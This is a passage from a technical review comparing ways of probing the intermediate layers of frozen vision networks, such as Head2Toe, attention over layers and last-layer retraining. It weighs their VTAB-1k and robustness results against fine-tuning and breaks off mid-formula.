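where $w_{ij}$ is now the weight that connects feature i to class j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary penalty on squared weights gets weaker as the weights shrink, so it leaves many small weights in place. The group lasso pushes a feature's weights towards zero with the same force however small they are. A feature that helps no class ends up with weights close to zero for all of them.

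Head2Toe uses the temporary head only to rank the features by their scores $s_i$. It then keeps the highest-scoring features and trains a new head on them without a penalty. It chooses what fraction to keep for each task by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the training images for testing. On the house numbers, Head2Toe kept 0.5% of the 1.7 million features from ResNet-50, or about 8,500.

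The scores identify useful features well. When Evci and colleagues trained heads on successive groups of 2,048 features, from highest-ranked to lowest, average accuracy fell steadily. But most of the gain over a standard probe came from including the other layers, not from selecting features. Standard probes averaged 57.0% with ResNet-50 and 52.8% with ViT-B. The best penalised head on all features, without selection, averaged 64.6% and 62.7%, compared with 65.8% and 63.3% for Head2Toe.

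The choice of tokens mattered more than feature selection. When Head2Toe used only the summary token from each layer of the ViT-B, its average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.3%, and its accuracy on the structured tasks fell by more than eight points. Adding the summary tokens to the averaged features changed almost nothing.

### Features or whole layers?

Evci and colleagues compared selecting individual features with selecting whole layers, using 29,800 features from across ResNet-50 and keeping the same number of features each time. Selecting individual features was better on average and on every task except flowers and retinopathy, which uses photographs of the retina. Whole layers did worse overall even though there are far fewer of them to choose from, which lowers the chance of picking one that happens to suit the training images but is no better on new ones. The best results came from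 keeping about 1,000 features.

Selecting a whole layer includes its irrelevant features as well as its useful ones. Each irrelevant feature gives the head another way to fit chance patterns in the training set and takes up space that a useful feature from another layer could fill. Evci and colleagues suggest that selecting individual features works better than selecting whole layers because it combines the best features from many layers and leaves out the rest.

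The useful features also differ between tasks. Most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 20% of their selected features, and even the most similar artificial tasks shared only about 40%. Head2Toe chose later layers more often overall, but drew more on early layers for artificial images. Accuracy usually fell when it used features selected for a different task, so an engineer can't reuse one set of features for every new task.

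### Results on VTAB-1k

The table shows average accuracies. The group averages were calculated from the published results for each task. Both networks were pretrained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

| Backbone and method | Natural | Specialized | Structured | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, linear probe | 65.2 | 80.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 |
| ResNet-50, Head2Toe | 70.5 | 81.6 | 53.7 | 65.8 |
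| ResNet-50, fine-tuning | 63.0 | 80.3 | 55.9 | 63.6 |
| ViT-B, linear probe | 59.7 | 78.0 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| ViT-B, Head2Toe | 71.3 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuning | 65.2 | 81.7 | 52.2 | 63.2 |

Head2Toe beat the linear probe by about nine points with ResNet-50 and ten with ViT-B. On average, it also slightly outperformed fine-tuning with ResNet-50 and roughly matched it with ViT-B.

Like a standard probe, Head2Toe trains on saved features. With ResNet-50, this took about 0.6% of the computation needed for fine-tuning. Each adapted model, including a record of which features it uses, took about 1% of the storage of a fine-tuned model, but 5.7 times that of a standard probe. Head2Toe saves no computation over fine-tuning at prediction time, since both methods run the whole backbone.

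Fine-tuning did poorly on some of the natural tasks. On photographs of 397 kinds of scene, with two or three training images per class, fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 16.6%, while a linear probe scored 34.4%. With ResNet-50, intermediate layers added almost nothing on the natural tasks except the house numbers, where accuracy rose from 47.5% to 84.1%. On the other six, the linear probe and Head2Toe both averaged about 68%, so Head2Toe's lead over fine-tuning there comes from leaving the backbone frozen rather than using intermediate layers.

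*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the ranking of 32 models on VTAB changed with the groups of tasks included, and it warns against relying on a single average. Likewise, a benchmark with more structured tasks would favour fine-tuning, and one with more natural tasks would favour Head2Toe.

### Does it win far from ImageNet?

Evci and colleagues say a key advantage of Head2Toe over fine-tuning is better accuracy on tasks far from ImageNet. Sorting the tasks by domain affinity lets us check this against their published accuracies. With ResNet-50, Head2Toe beat fine-tuning on all 11 tasks with the highest affinity, though sometimes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Each method won four of the eight tasks with the lowest affinity, and fine-tuning won the three furthest from ImageNet. With ViT-B, fine-tuning won six of the same eight.

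The dSprites location task alone has a large effect on the ResNet-50 averages, because fine-tuning scored 94.8% on it and Head2Toe scored 64.9%. Without that task, Head2Toe would lead on the structured group by 52.1% to 50.3% with ResNet-50, but fine-tuning would still lead by more than three points with ViT-B. Fine-tuning's largest win with ViT-B was on counting objects, where it scored 71.5% against 49.3%.

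The dSprites result also conflicts with the idea that fine-tuning only uses existing features. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same 1,000 images reached 87.9%, far above Head2Toe, so a network can evidently learn good new features for this task from very little data. Averaging over neighbouring positions may also have hurt Head2Toe, because it blurs the location the head must identify. Tu, Mai and Chao (2022), in *Visual Query Tuning*, criticise this averaging because it does not depend on the task. When they replaced it with learned summaries of each layer in a ViT-B, accuracy on dSprites location rose from 52.3% to 65.9%, still below fine-tuning's 74.5%.

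Head2Toe recovered much of what a standard probe misses on unfamiliar tasks. On the structured group, it closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the linear probe and fine-tuning with ResNet-50, and about seven-tenths with ViT-B. These gains are large for a frozen backbone, but fine-tuning still scored higher.

Evci and colleagues also combined the two methods by selecting features with Head2Toe, then using held-out training images to decide for each task whether to fine-tune the backbone as well. This raised the average to 68.0% with ResNet-50 and 67.9% with ViT-B, and beat ordinary fine-tuning on the structured tasks with both networks. Intermediate features can therefore add to the benefit of fine-tuning as well as replace part of it.

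### How strong was the fine-tuning baseline?

Evci and colleagues searched much more widely for good Head2Toe settings than for good fine-tuning settings. For each task, they tried Head2Toe with 24 combinations of learning rate, training length, penalty strength and layer size, and with several fractions of features to keep for each combination. They tried fine-tuning with only four combinations of learning rate and training length, because it took about 200 times as much computation. The comparison is reasonable for someone with a fixed amount of computation, but it doesn't show how well fine-tuning can do.

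Hyperparameter tuning can change the result by several points. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* (2024), Mai, Zhang and colleagues carefully tuned every method on VTAB-1k, using a ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Full fine-tuning averaged 70.0%. For the same kind of backbone, *Aggregate, Decompose, and Fine-Tune* (2023) reports 65.6%, and *Visual Instance-aware Prompt Tuning* (2025) uses the same figure as its baseline. Differences in image preprocessing may explain part of this 4.4-point gap, but the gap is twice as large as Head2Toe's lead over fine-tuning with ResNet-50, so better tuning could plausibly reverse that result.

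### Training a small part of the backbone

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls between freezing the backbone and fine-tuning all of it. It changes or adds only a small number of weights, but these weights can alter the features in every layer. BitFit, for example, trains only the network's bias terms, which make up about 0.1% of a ViT-B's parameters. Visual prompt tuning adds a few trainable tokens to the input of every block.

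Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient and Memory-Efficient Tuning for Vision Transformer*, tested both on a ViT-B pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, as in the Head2Toe experiments. They also tested their own method, SynQT, which trains a small separate network to extract information from the frozen backbone's intermediate layers.

| Method on ViT-B | Structured tasks | All 19 tasks |
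|---|---|---|
| Head2Toe | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| BitFit | 49.4 | 65.8 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| SynQT | 56.2 | 68.5 |

The table weights all 19 tasks equally, so its averages for the last three methods differ from the published ones. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the three groups, which gives the four specialized tasks as much weight as the eight structured ones. SynQT beats Head2Toe by about five points when both are averaged the same way. The gap in their paper is 8.1 points because it compares a group average for SynQT (71.4%) with a task average for Head2Toe (63.3%).

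The results come from different research groups, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But Tu and colleagues reported 62.3% for Head2Toe with the same type of backbone, close to the original figure, so its lower score probably isn't due to chance in one experiment.

The results of Mai and colleagues agree with this, although their backbone had more pretraining and they didn't test Head2Toe. With 1,000 examples, 13 of their 14 parameter-efficient methods scored between 74.7% and 77.6%, well above full fine-tuning (70.0%) and a linear probe (61.9%), so matching full fine-tuning at this data size is no longer a strong result. On CIFAR-100, BitFit reached 86.5%, compared with 78.1% for a linear probe and 62.4% for full fine-tuning. BitFit also beat full fine-tuning by about six points on the structured tasks. Small changes to the backbone can therefore adapt its features to unfamiliar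 images without the loss of accuracy that full fine-tuning causes on familiar ones.

A larger backbone doesn't necessarily help a linear head catch up with fine-tuning. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) tested a simplified Head2Toe on a network about 250 times the size of ViT-B. It averaged 70.1% on VTAB-1k, compared with 63.2% for a linear probe and 76.7% for fine-tuning. On the structured tasks, it scored 48.2%, compared with 61.8% for fine-tuning. The seven-point gain over a probe is similar to the original Head2Toe result, but unlike the original, this version didn't match fine-tuning. The full method might have done somewhat better, since this version skipped feature selection and averaged each layer over all its tokens.

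Head2Toe's remaining advantage is that it takes less compute and memory to train. BitFit trains very few weights, but it still has to pass gradients back through the whole network at every step. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, with a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, this took 7.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11.1 for full fine-tuning and 2.5 for a linear probe. A head on saved features needs no gradients from the backbone, so an engineer can train it on a machine that couldn't fine-tune the network.

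## Which way of combining layers works best?

For vision models, attention over layers has the strongest results. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested it with nine models on 20 datasets, and it beat a linear probe on the last layer's summary token by 5.54 points on average. Joining the features from all layers and training one linear head on them gained 3.80 points but lowered accuracy on four datasets. An attention probe on all tokens of the last layer alone gained 5.31 points, so better pooling can help about as much as adding layers.

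### Linear combinations

Let $h_l$ be the vector that a probe reads from layer l. Concatenation joins the vectors of all L layers end to end and trains one linear head on the result:

$$W\,[h_1; h_2; \ldots; h_L] + b = \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_l h_l + b.$$

The right-hand side splits the weights $W$ into one matrix $W_l$ per layer. Head2Toe is a version of this method that keeps only the most useful features.

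Another option is to train a separate probe on each layer and combine their predictions. Adler, Brandstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion*, did this for tasks with five classes and 5 to 50 labelled images of each. They trained a network on part of ImageNet, then applied it to plant diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Each probe starts with zero weights and takes a few large training steps, and the method adds up the probes' class scores:

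$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{l} W_l h_l\Big).$$

Combining the last six layers worked best, and the method set new records on all four datasets.

Adding scores can give a different answer from averaging probabilities, because one very confident probe can outweigh two others in the sum. Suppose three probes give class A probabilities of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, and class B the rest. The average for A is 0.46, so B wins. Adding the scores multiplies the odds, which gives $99 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 6.2$, or a probability of 0.86 for A.

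Adler and colleagues' formula has the same form as concatenation, so the two methods differ only in training. Concatenation trains all the tables together, which lets one layer correct another. Suppose an early layer has a single feature, c + n, where c is the colour to predict and n is unrelated to it, and a later layer has the single feature n. A joint head can use weights of 1 and −1, which leaves exactly c. A separate probe on the later layer keeps a weight near zero because n is unrelated to colour, so n continues to disturb the prediction. However, joint training has more ways to fit chance patterns when there are few examples.

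The weighted sum comes from ELMo, a language model by Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo has two main layers above its input layer, so it gives three vectors for each word. Each new task learns its own mixture of them:

$$\gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j h_j.$$

The weights $s_j$ come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one, and γ rescales the weighted sum. A linear head W on this sum computes $\sum_j (\gamma s_j W) h_j$, so it applies the same matrix W to every layer, multiplied by a different number for each. This adds very few parameters, but it works well only if a given feature has a similar meaning at every depth. The residual stream makes that more plausible in a transformer, because each block adds to the same vector. In the colour example, the weighted sum fails because positive weights can't subtract n.

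Peters and colleagues fed the mixture into a separate network for each task rather than into a linear probe. On question answering, the score was 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with its top layer and 85.2 with all three layers. On two other tasks, using all layers instead of the top one added 0.4 and 0.7 points. More than half of these gains remained when a strong penalty kept the mixture close to a plain average, so learning which layers to prefer made little difference.

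### Weights that depend on the image

After training, all three linear methods use fixed layer weights for every input, while attention can change the weights from one image to the next.

Visual Query Tuning, by Tu and colleagues, uses attention inside each layer to summarise its tokens. It adds a few learned vectors, $P_l$, which act as queries in the block's own frozen attention. If $Z_l$ holds the normalised tokens that enter the attention step, one attention head computes

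$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(P_l W_Q)(Z_l W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) Z_l W_V,$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the block's existing weights and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The rest of the block processes these summaries, and a linear head reads the summaries from all blocks together. The original tokens never draw on the added queries, so the backbone's own features stay the same. The method therefore learns how to pool each layer, then combines the layers by concatenation.

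Ciernik and colleagues apply attention across layers instead. From each layer they take the summary token and the average of the patch tokens, which gives 24 vectors for a network with 12 layers. They stack these as the rows of a table H. A learned query q then assigns weights to the rows, separately in each attention head m:

$$\alpha_m = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(q W_Q^{(m)})(H W_K^{(m)})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

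These matrices are new and trained for the task. The module uses the weights to average transformed versions of the 24 vectors, joins the results from all heads, and passes them through another matrix and a linear classifier.

This is closer to concatenation than it looks. Everything after the weighting is linear, so the matrices that follow head m can be multiplied into a single table $C_m$. The class scores are then

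$$\sum_{r=1}^{24} \Big(\sum_m \alpha_{m,r}(x)\, C_m\Big) h_r(x) + b.$$

If the weights $\alpha_{m,r}$ were the same for every image x, this would be an ordinary linear head on the concatenated vectors. Any advantage over concatenation must therefore come from weights that vary between images, or from training that finds a better solution.

### How large are the heads?

The table compares the methods for a ViT-B (12 layers of width 768) and a task with 100 classes. The third column shows how many numbers an engineer would have to save per image to train the head without rerunning the backbone.

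| Method | Trained parameters | Saved numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last summary token | 76,900 | 768 |
| Weighted sum of 12 summary tokens | 76,913 | 9,216 |
| Separate probes on 12 summary tokens | 922,800 | 9,216 |
| Visual Query Tuning, one query per layer | 930,916 | 1,815,552 |
| Concatenation, two vectors per layer | 1,843,300 | 18,432 |
| Attention over the same 24 vectors | 4,803,172 | 18,432 |
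| Concatenation of every token in every layer | 181,555,300 | 1,815,552 |

Ciernik and colleagues' formula gives the attention module $8d^2 + 10d$ parameters for layers of width $d$. With $d = 768$, the module has 4,726,272 parameters, and the classifier adds 76,900 for 100 classes. The module's size does not depend on the number of layers, and each extra class adds only 769 parameters, compared with 18,433 for concatenation. Concatenation therefore has more parameters than attention from about 268 classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, concatenation has 18.4 million parameters and attention has 5.5 million.

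Ciernik and colleagues describe their probe as smaller than 5% of the backbone, but by their own counts it is 2.8% for a ViT-L and 5.5% for a ViT-B.

### Concatenation or attention?

The comparison covers three sizes each of CLIP (which learns to match images with captions), DINOv2, and ViT (trained on labelled images). Ciernik and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The table shows the average gain, in points, across the nine models over a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. "Two summaries" means the summary token and the average of the patches.

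| Dataset | Baseline accuracy | Last layer, two summaries, linear | All layers, concatenation | All layers, attention | Last layer, all tokens, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 56.1 | +6.9 | +24.4 | +27.3 | +30.3 |
| Traffic signs | 71.5 | +4.2 | +8.8 | +13.5 | +18.0 |
| Facial expressions | 59.1 | +2.2 | +6.3 | +10.1 | +7.7 |
| Retinopathy | 45.8 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +6.9 | +1.9 |
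| Tissue samples (PCAM) | 82.0 | +1.4 | +5.3 | +2.9 | +5.0 |
| Aircraft | 55.7 | −1.0 | −1.6 | +6.4 | +9.3 |
| Pets | 94.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 75.7 | +1.3 | +3.8 | +5.5 | +5.3 |

Attention over layers raised the nine-model average on every dataset, though by less than one point on five of them. Without the house-number dataset, the mean gain falls from 5.5 to 4.4 points.

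Concatenation did worse than the baseline on pets, aircraft, cars and flowers. The result for pets is fairly consistent across the models, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. For aircraft the standard deviation is 5.0 points, so concatenation probably helped some models and harmed others. Most of the average loss on aircraft also appears when the head uses only the last layer's two summaries, so intermediate layers aren't the main cause.

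Overfitting is a likely cause of these losses. With a ViT-B, concatenation produces 18,432 features, and all four datasets have fewer than 8,200 training images. But concatenation improved results by 4.0 points on a texture dataset with 1,880 training images, so it isn't always harmful when the training set is small. Earlier layers may have added more useful information for textures than for pets, which the last layer already classified well.

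On PCAM, where the task is detecting cancer in small images of tissue, attention gained 2.9 points and concatenation gained 5.3. Ciernik and colleagues attribute attention's smaller gain to overfitting, because attention did much better on the training images than on the test images. Overfitting is surprising here because PCAM has 262,144 training images, far more than most of the other datasets. They suggest that the dataset's size contributed, since it led to 5,120 training steps, about four times as many as the next largest number in their comparison of training lengths. They also point out that the diagnosis depends on a small region, and averaging over patches blurs it. Stopping training earlier would be a simple test of the first explanation.

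Ciernik and colleagues ran each experiment once, but they repeated the attention probe with five random seeds on one DINOv2 model. The standard deviation was below one point on every dataset, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain gains of several points. They didn't report the same check for concatenation.

The conference version, *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* (2026), calls the method attentive layer fusion and again uses 20 datasets. Its abstract gives no average gain, so the 5.54-point figure comes from the January preprint. Ciernik and colleagues' conference slides still describe concatenation as unstable.

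The exact form of attention seems to matter little. On four datasets, Ciernik and colleagues replaced their module with three other designs, including the one from *Attention, Please!*, and all beat the last-layer probe by similar amounts.

### Is the information lost with depth or in pooling?

A linear probe on the last layer's summary token uses only one of that layer's tokens. If a probe on all layers does better, the last layer may have lost the information, or the information may still be in its other tokens.

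House numbers are a clear case of the second possibility. Attention over all layers gained 27.3 points, but attention over all tokens of the last layer gained 30.3. The last layer must still contain most of the information a probe needs to identify the digit. The photographs often include parts of neighbouring digits, so the position of each feature matters. A single summary can mix the central digit with the others.

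Across the 20 datasets, adding layers and adding tokens helped by similar amounts. Attention over the two summaries of the last layer gained only 1.84 points. Adding the same summaries from the other layers raised the gain to 5.54, and using all tokens of the last layer instead raised it to 5.31. Leaving out either retinopathy or Country-211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, would put the all-token probe ahead.

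Attention over layers beat the all-token probe on 14 of the 20 datasets, and its median gain was 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the all-token probe. The all-token probe did much better on a few tasks that need fine spatial detail, such as recognising traffic signs and aircraft. On retinopathy, the all-token probe recovered less than a third of the gain from using all layers, so pooling can't explain every benefit of intermediate features.

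Attention over layers may have a slight advantage in this comparison, because Ciernik and colleagues tuned it more. They tried seven strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for their own method but used one fixed value for the all-token probe. Some of that probe's poor results might improve with better settings.

The two approaches also work together. In a smaller experiment on four datasets, Ciernik and colleagues gave an attention probe all the tokens from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. It outperformed both the all-token probe on the last layer and attention over layer summaries. The improvement was small on CIFAR-100 and satellite images but large on traffic signs.

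MAE backbones depend even more on their patch tokens, because pretraining doesn't train the summary token to describe the image. With a base-size MAE, attention over the layer summaries beat a last-layer probe on averaged patches by 22.4 points, but reading all tokens of the last layer worked better still. The 22.4-point gap therefore doesn't mean that MAE's last layer is missing a great deal of information.

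### A few layers, spread out

Using every layer may be unnecessary, since neighbouring layers usually have similar features. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) with ComBo, a method designed mainly for combining several backbones. For each patch of an image, ComBo joins the vectors from the chosen blocks and compresses them to 128 numbers. A small transformer with 1.7 million parameters then combines the patches. Unlike Head2Toe, ComBo doesn't average neighbouring patches first.

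These are its validation accuracies on VTAB-1k, with one ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The average gives the three groups of tasks equal weight.

| Blocks used | Natural | Specialized | Structured | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| Last 6 | 77.6 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 69.1 |
| Every second block, starting with block 2 | 78.9 | 85.5 | 56.2 | 73.5 |
| All 12 | 79.3 | 85.6 | 56.5 | 73.8 |

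Six blocks spread through the network scored 0.3 points lower than all 12, a difference too small to mean much because each task has only 200 validation images. They did much better than six consecutive blocks. The first six lacked features for ordinary photographs, and the last six lacked those for the layout of a scene.

Ramtoula and colleagues report 63.6% for the last block alone. Compared with that figure, the six spread blocks added 9.9 points and all 12 blocks added 10.2, reaching 73.8%. The table that lists the 63.6% also gives 76.5% for all blocks, but that row repeats the results of a fine-tuned model and conflicts with the rest of the paper, so 73.8% is the safer figure to use.

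Adler and colleagues found the last six layers best, but they used a different network and trained a separate probe on each layer. The evidence for using spread layers also comes from only one backbone and one method. The experiment with a probe on layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 suggests that three or four layers are enough, but Ciernik and colleagues didn't compare that probe with one on all tokens of all layers.

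ComBo's results also depend on how it handles tokens. When Ramtoula and colleagues replaced its transformer with a linear head but kept all 12 blocks, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 65.1%, only slightly better than the full method using just the last block. So on these tasks, extra layers helped much more when the head could also combine patches non-linearly.

Scaling the features matters too. Removing the step in ComBo that brings every layer to a common scale lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, almost entirely on structured tasks. Peters and colleagues also found that normalising each layer's features before adding them sometimes helped.

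Combining layers stopped helping once the backbone had adapted to the task. After parameter-efficient fine-tuning, ComBo scored 76.9% with the last block and 76.5% with all 12 blocks. This agrees with Odonnat and colleagues' finding that the best layer is at the end after fine-tuning.

### What remains of a linear probe's simplicity?

All of these methods keep the backbone frozen and avoid choosing a single best layer. However, those that use the last layer must run the whole network at prediction time, whereas a probe on one intermediate layer can skip every block after it.

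Training attention over layers is still much faster than fine-tuning. For the base-size models, Ciernik and colleagues report average training times of 0.8 minutes for a linear probe, 5.1 for attention over layers, 35.3 for attention over all tokens of the last layer and 184.7 for fine-tuning. Attention over layers came within about four points of fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and within about one point on satellite images, but was 12 to 16 points behind on traffic signs. They used fixed settings for fine-tuning, so tuning those settings carefully might widen the gaps.

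Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, and it remains convex when the layers' features are concatenated. Separate probes also keep this property if each one trains until its loss stops falling. Fitting a weighted sum of layers is not convex, even though its predictions are linear in the features, because it learns both the layer weights and the classifier weights that multiply them. Visual Query Tuning, attention over layers and ComBo also lose convexity, so a poor result may come from the training settings instead of the features.

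A good result from an attention module or a small transformer is also harder to interpret than one from a linear probe on a single layer. The probe measures what the layer makes linearly available, while the module or transformer does some of the processing itself. Ciernik and colleagues use the attention weights to show which layers matter, and find more weight on late layers for pets and on intermediate layers for satellite images and facial expressions. These weights are only a rough guide, because a layer's effect on the prediction also depends on its features and on the matrices that transform them.

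## Do intermediate-layer probes hold up better when the test data change?

A classifier that fails on new data may still have good features in its last layer but give them the wrong weights. Refitting those weights on labelled target data, meaning labelled examples like those in the test set, solves much of the problem. If a probe can train only on the original data, an intermediate layer often works much better than the last, especially in convolutional networks. But so far researchers have used labelled target data to choose that layer.

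### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 training images and conflicts with it in 240. The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and the smallest has 56 training images. A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on the training set but 0% accurate on the two groups where the background conflicts with the bird.

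Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet weights. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. The researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey to find out whether such networks had learned to recognise the birds. In this experiment, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any images in which the bird and background conflicted rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned features for recognising birds, but their output heads relied too heavily on the background.

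Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, discards the output head and fits a new one on held-out data with equal numbers of images from every group. The fit includes a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and the final weights are averaged over ten balanced samples. The table gives worst-group accuracies. Group DRO, a strong alternative, trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and requires group labels for the entire training set.

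| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (is this person blond?) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (is this comment toxic?) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the misleading cue is gender, because blond men make up only 1% of the data. Retraining the last layer nearly doubled worst-group accuracy there. But it lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2% when groups are weighted by their share of the training data, because the background is a useful clue in data with those proportions.

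A simple model shows why balanced data helps. Let the label y be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and suppose both kinds are equally common. The features include b, which indicates the type of bird, and g, which indicates the background. Each is +1 or −1, and they match y with probabilities $p_b$ and $p_g$, independently of each other for a given y. The best linear score is then

$$s = b \log\frac{p_b}{1-p_b} + g \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}.$$

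If $p_b = 0.9$ and $p_g = 0.95$, the weights are about 2.2 and 2.9. The prediction then follows the background in every conflict, so accuracy on the conflicting groups is 0%. In balanced data, $p_g = 0.5$, so the background's weight is log 1 = 0 and accuracy is 90% in every group.

Training a new linear classifier on the final-layer features works only if those features contain usable information about what should determine the label. Kirichenko and colleagues tested extreme cases with pictures made of two halves, where the top half showed a 0 or a 1 and predicted the training label perfectly. The networks ignored the bottom half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear classifier could still identify the bottom half accurately from the final-layer features if it showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

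Results on ImageNet also suggest a limit to refitting only the last layer. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 chooses the shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading cues.

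### Training only on the original data

Uselis and Oh asked whether earlier layers contain features that hold up better under such changes. They froze networks that others had trained and fitted a linear probe at every layer. They trained the probes on labelled target data in the "few-shot" setting, as in last-layer retraining, and only on the network's own training data in the "zero-shot" setting.

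The study covers nine datasets, by Uselis and Oh's count, with four kinds of change between training and test data. Some change the link between a cue and the label, and others change the proportions of groups. The rest add noise and blur or change the style of the images. The largest gains came on datasets with groups. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Uselis and Oh used networks that Kirichenko and colleagues had released. MultiCelebA is a harder variant with several misleading cues at once. These are the worst-group accuracies:

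| Dataset | Last layer, original data | Best earlier layer, original data | Last layer, target data | Best earlier layer, target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

With only the original training data, the best earlier layer beats the last by 8 points on Waterbirds and by about 25 on the other two. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it slightly outperforms the 86.7% and 81.1% reached by Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with more weight on images that were difficult for the first.

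The advantage on Waterbirds disappears when there is ample target data. In a separate layer-by-layer comparison, the best earlier layer scores 94.0% and the last layer 93.9%. These figures are slightly higher than those in the table because Uselis and Oh picked the probe settings on the test set. A gap of about three points remains on MultiCelebA. The gap was 16.8 points for a ResNet on coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicts the training labels better than the digit itself does but doesn't predict the test labels. That comparison also used the test set to pick the layer.

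Uselis and Oh report that earlier layers help even more when target data is scarce. When they trained the probes on at most 3% of the target data, the best earlier layer led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. However, they used the rest of the target data, at least 97% of it, to choose the layer and the training settings. An engineer with only a few labelled examples could not make that choice as reliably, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would gain.

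The zero-shot gains were smaller for other kinds of change. On CIFAR-10-C, at the strongest level of corruption, the best earlier layer added 2 to 5 points, depending on the network. On CIFAR-100-C, it added 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 for a vision transformer. On variants of ImageNet, the average gain was about 2 points for silhouettes and for images with conflicting shape and texture, 0.9 points for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, and 0.3 for ImageNet-R, which includes art and other renditions. Uselis and Oh chose the layer for these ImageNet variants using the test images themselves, so these gains are upper bounds.

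Vision transformers also gained little when the probes were trained on target data. The best earlier layer added 1.1 points on the coloured digits and 1.3 on CIFAR-10-C, but lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100-C.

Probing an earlier layer usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unchanged data, where the last layer was best or close to it. An engineer who expects both ordinary and unusual images would have to weigh that loss against the gain on the unusual ones.

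### An earlier layer, or the same one without pooling?

Some of these gains come from skipping pooling rather than from depth. Uselis and Oh divide a ResNet into eight layers. Layer 7 is the final feature map, and layer 8 is that map averaged over all positions in the image. A probe on layer 7 therefore uses the same convolutional features as a probe on layer 8, but it can give each position its own weights. In a ResNet-50 with images of the usual size, its input has about 100,000 numbers (2,048 features at 49 positions) instead of 2,048.

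On Waterbirds, layer 7 reaches 86.7% in the zero-shot setting, which is almost all of the improvement from 79.4% to 87.1%. Using less processed features therefore adds little on this dataset.

Keeping the positions separate should help if birds are usually near the middle of the picture and scenery near the edges. A bird feature based on the middle would then be more reliable than one averaged over the whole image, which would raise $p_b$ in the simple model above. Once $p_b$ exceeds 0.95, the bird outweighs the background whenever the two conflict, even with weights from unbalanced data. Uselis and Oh did not test this explanation.

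Depth seems to matter more on CelebA, where layer 5, the second of the network's four groups of blocks, reaches 80.6% without target data. But layer 5's features are also unpooled, so it's unclear how much of the 25-point gain over the last layer would remain if the last layer's features were unpooled too.

### The sensitivity score

Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers do better because their features change less when the data change. To measure this, they compared training and test images from the same group, such as blond men. For two sets of images A and B, the average squared distance between their features at layer l is

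$$\mathrm{dist}_l(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \lVert r_l(a) - r_l(b) \rVert^2.$$

With D for a group's training images and T for its test images, the sensitivity score is

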